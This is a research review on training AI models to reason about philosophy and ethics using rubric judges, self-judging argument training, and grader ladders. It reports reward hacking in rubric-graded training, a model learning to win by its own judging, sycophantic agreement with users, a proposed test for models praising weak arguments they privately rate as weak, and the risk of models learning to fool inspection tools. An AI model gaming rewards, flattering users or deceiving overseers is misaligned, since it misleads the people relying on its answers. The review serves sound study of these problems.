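Researchers have begun to train models on tasks whose answers no program can check. Many use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, says that breaking quality into criteria makes it possible to check answers that no program could verify as a whole.

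*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics, or grading criteria, and another to apply them. It rewards both models when their judgement matches a recorded preference between two answers. If those preferences favour fluent answers over well-argued ones, the rubrics will probably favour them too.

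In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how errors in rubric grading change during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions while GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics. At regular intervals, three much stronger models checked the criteria for which the small model had newly received credit. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When a better model applied the rubrics, the share was 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

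On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The weaker judge's rewards kept rising during the decline.

The judges typically gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, came close to the required claim without making it, or only covered the right topic. Judges using a philosophical rubric could make the same mistakes. For example, they could give a model credit for "states the strongest objection and answers it" when it had stated a weak objection and dismissed it.

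Using a better judge does not fix a bad rubric. After the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These judges were also models, so they may have been wrong. In medicine, researchers can often settle such a disagreement by checking the evidence about patients, but most philosophical questions have no comparable evidence.

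### Training a model on moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that it would also learn to judge them well. They encoded 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that, in each dilemma as encoded, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments, in both orders, and the winning arguments earned a higher reward.

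The model was a reasonable judge to start with. In a test on pairs of other arguments where a large group of people strongly preferred one, it chose the same one 93% of the time. This figure excludes pairs on which it gave no clear verdict or its choice changed with the order of the arguments.

Training made the model more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. On a separate set of ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

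But its moral judgment did not improve. When given each side of a personal dispute separately, it told both sides they were in the right 44% of the time, compared with 45% before training. It accepted a user's framing of a problem 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Because the researchers assigned the moral theory, the reward could teach the model how to argue for each theory but not which theory is right. This sensibly avoids training in the researchers' own opinions. Disappointingly, better arguments, as the judge measured them, did not lead to better judgments. The model was very small by 2026 standards, and a larger one was much less sensitive to the order of the arguments it judged, so the plan might work better with a larger model.

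A simpler method, putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, also had mixed results. The model took both sides in only 27% of disputes, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. Measuring only one of these rates would have given a developer a misleading impression.

### Plausibility as a test

Dai has argued in online discussion that developers should train a model by some method other than rewarding philosophical answers that people find plausible. They should have an independent reason to think the model will be good at philosophy, and then use plausibility only to detect mistakes. The existence of rival traditions suggests that people who begin in confusion can come to find very different philosophies plausible, depending on where they start. Training for plausibility could therefore lead to any of these philosophies.

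Another participant asked how else anyone could train such a model. The obvious alternatives are to imitate human philosophers, to train on questions where people are confident of the answer, or to reward consistency, but that participant thought these mostly amount to training for plausibility too. Putting a model in situations where good philosophy helps it succeed at something else might avoid this problem, but neither participant knew what such a situation would look like.

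Dai's advice is good, because a test catches more errors when nobody has trained the model to pass it. But developers can lose this advantage without noticing. Suppose a bad training method has a 30% chance of producing a model that passes the test. If developers discard each model that fails and try again, they have a 97% chance of getting a model that passes within ten attempts. To avoid this, they would have to limit the number of attempts or save some tests for the end.

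Dai has also suggested training one model purely to persuade, then taking a second model that does philosophy and subtracting what the first one learned. This might remove some rhetorical tricks, but it could also make the second model's arguments worse. Clear and valid arguments are persuasive too, and nobody knows whether a model stores the ability to make them separately from the ability to use tricks.

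One of Dai's worries is that partial success would give people a false sense of security. If models seemed much better at philosophy than they were, many people would start to trust them and could be hard to talk out of it.

### A ladder of graders

Several people have proposed ways to train models to do philosophy better than people can. In one plan, which Bentham’s Bulldog describes, philosophers grade models on their philosophical skill, and developers use the grades to produce better models. Those models grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on four assumptions:

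1. People and models can recognize better philosophy than they can produce.
2. This remains true at every level of skill.
3. Graders can reward good reasoning without rewarding agreement with themselves.
4. Enough skill in reasoning leads to the truth.

The assumption about recognition is plausible. As Bentham's Bulldog says, it is easier to see that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it as well as he does. But admirers can still miss a philosopher's mistakes. Parfit's reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion impressed readers for decades before he called it a mistake.

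There is little evidence about whether the advantage lasts as the graders change. The moral argument experiment tested something like a single step, because the model that wrote the arguments also judged them and changed as it learned. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the model agreed with people 82% of the time both before and after training, counting only pairs where both versions gave a clear verdict. But the trained model failed to give a clear verdict on 47% of all pairs, up from 34% before training. It had learned to write arguments that won when it was the judge, but its judging had not improved.

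Small failures could also accumulate. If each generation of graders has a 5% chance of acquiring a lasting blind spot, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have appeared after 20 generations. Later graders may be unable to detect it, especially since judge models tend to give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Graders have difficulty separating a model's skill from their agreement with it when its conclusion looks absurd. Bentham's Bulldog allows that some conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, are evidence of bad reasoning. But in philosophy, people often disagree about which conclusions are absurd. A grader who thinks no good argument could lead to the Repugnant Conclusion will mark down a model for reaching it, while another may admire the model for following the argument that far.

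The last assumption is about philosophical truth. Bentham's Bulldog compares philosophy to biology, where a competent student can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists became convinced partly by fossils and by comparing living species. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. If so, graders who climbed the ladder would become more skilful without ever settling on one answer.

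Developers could test whether skill leads to the truth by starting several ladders, one with Kantian graders, another with utilitarians and so on. If each ladder ended with its original graders' conclusions, that would be strong evidence against the idea. If they all reached the same conclusions, that would be some evidence for it, as long as the models had not learned those conclusions from the same texts.

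How much models agree may also depend on the task. Shao found that simulated groups agreed too readily on a logic puzzle, but that they held on to their opinions more than the real students did in a small comparison using a discussion of AI in hiring.

An easier experiment would be to build the ladder in mathematics and hide the answer key from every grader. After ten generations, the developers could check the models' answers against the key. If the later models were more persuasive but no more accurate, there would be little reason to trust the plan in philosophy, where errors are harder to see.

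### Selecting methods on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a plan by Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, is arguably more promising. Developers would train several highly capable AIs to use different general methods of reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another on simple general principles. The developers would see which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they could check the answers, and then ask that AI about philosophy.

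This avoids the main weakness of the ladder, because reality does the grading and a persuasive wrong forecast still loses. It assumes, however, that:

1. the methods get different scores on questions with answers
2. the ones that score best there are also best at philosophy
3. an AI will use the same method when it turns to philosophy

Some methods probably carry over to philosophy from other fields. A preference for simple theories helps scientists, and it also gives good reason to reject the hypothesis that the universe is five minutes old. Models that do best on other tasks are usually better at rating philosophical arguments too. But letting models think for longer, which helps a lot in mathematics, did not reliably improve their ratings.

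The more serious difficulty is that two methods can give different answers in philosophy and score the same everywhere else. Halfers and thirders, who disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem, can solve the same equations and make the same election forecasts. Running the Sleeping Beauty experiment would not raise either side's score, because they already agree on what the results would be. The same is true of one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

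Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good methods may not be enough in ethics, where one may also need the right starting intuitions. A very capable AI might have better intuitions than people because it would be free of familiar biases, such as ignoring the size of problems too big to picture. That would remove some errors, but an AI could know exactly how many animals a policy affects without knowing how much each one matters. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several AIs that scored well, which would help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

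The plan assumes that philosophical questions have answers and that generally reliable reasoners tend to find them. If the two AIs with the highest scores gave opposite answers about ethics, we could not use the scores to decide which one to believe. Developers could check whether the ranking of methods carries over between subjects with known answers, for example by ranking the methods on physics and seeing whether that ranking predicts which do best in history or forecasting. If it doesn't, nobody should expect the ranking to carry over to philosophy.

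Another test would use questions that once belonged to philosophy and have since been settled. For example, a model trained only on text written by 1500 could be asked what comets are. If the methods that score best on other questions did no better than the remaining methods on these, that would be strong evidence against the plan. Success would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the questions people have managed to settle may be unusually easy.

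### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith sets a target for AI that doesn't require philosophical questions to have objectively right answers. Philosophers often work out how a concept applies to cases nobody had in mind when they learned it, and AIs will have to do the same. Suppose an AI can predict that someone will agree to a plan described one way but refuse it described another way, and both descriptions are accurate. The AI needs to know which description would be manipulative, and it can't just ask the person, because their answer may also depend on how it words the question.

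Carlsmith wants AIs to handle such cases with *human-like philosophy*, meaning the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith leaves open whether it is also the correct sort, especially in ethics. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, but people can still care a great deal about how an AI does it.

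An AI might fail to do human-like philosophy because it lacks the *capability*, or because it has the capability but not the *disposition* to use it. A con artist, for example, may understand what honesty requires and still deceive people. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to get the capability by default, since they will be better than people at intellectual tasks in general, and regards disposition as the main problem.

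The capability may not arrive as smoothly as that suggests. Shi and Haupt found that GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than the older and generally weaker GPT-4o at reproducing how philosophers' answers to different questions correlate. This is only weak evidence, because they tested survey answers predicted from brief profiles, which are very different from what people would endorse after careful thought. It would count against Carlsmith's expectation if models kept improving at science and mathematics but not at predicting people's considered judgments.

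Aiming for the answers a person would endorse on reflection assumes that reflection would lead them to definite answers. Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different philosophies, and compares this to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow. But one person might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, as the order effects among philosophers suggest. Researchers could give similar people the same arguments in different orders over several months and compare their final views. If the order still made a large difference, many questions would have no single answer that a person would endorse on reflection, and an AI could largely determine the person's answer by choosing the order of the arguments.

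A simple experiment could test a model's disposition. A researcher could ask the model to rate an anonymous argument, then have a user present the same argument as their own and say how much they hope it works. If the model rates the argument as weak in the first case but praises it in the second, it can recognize the weakness but doesn't always report it.

Carlsmith recommends training on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially by people facing real decisions, and having the best human judges evaluate the results. Researchers would then develop ways to evaluate philosophy that is beyond human ability, and tools for examining how a model reaches its conclusions. These tools would be useful because they probably make different errors from a judge who sees only the finished argument. They would become somewhat less useful if developers also used their results to reward the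 model, since it could then learn to fool them.

Carlsmith thinks that most philosophical mistakes would not be disastrous, and that an AI that is unsure can often ask someone. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't lie about its motives or kill people. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to help with the harder problems. Understanding manipulation can't be left for later, because the people working on those problems would already be relying on what the AIs told them.
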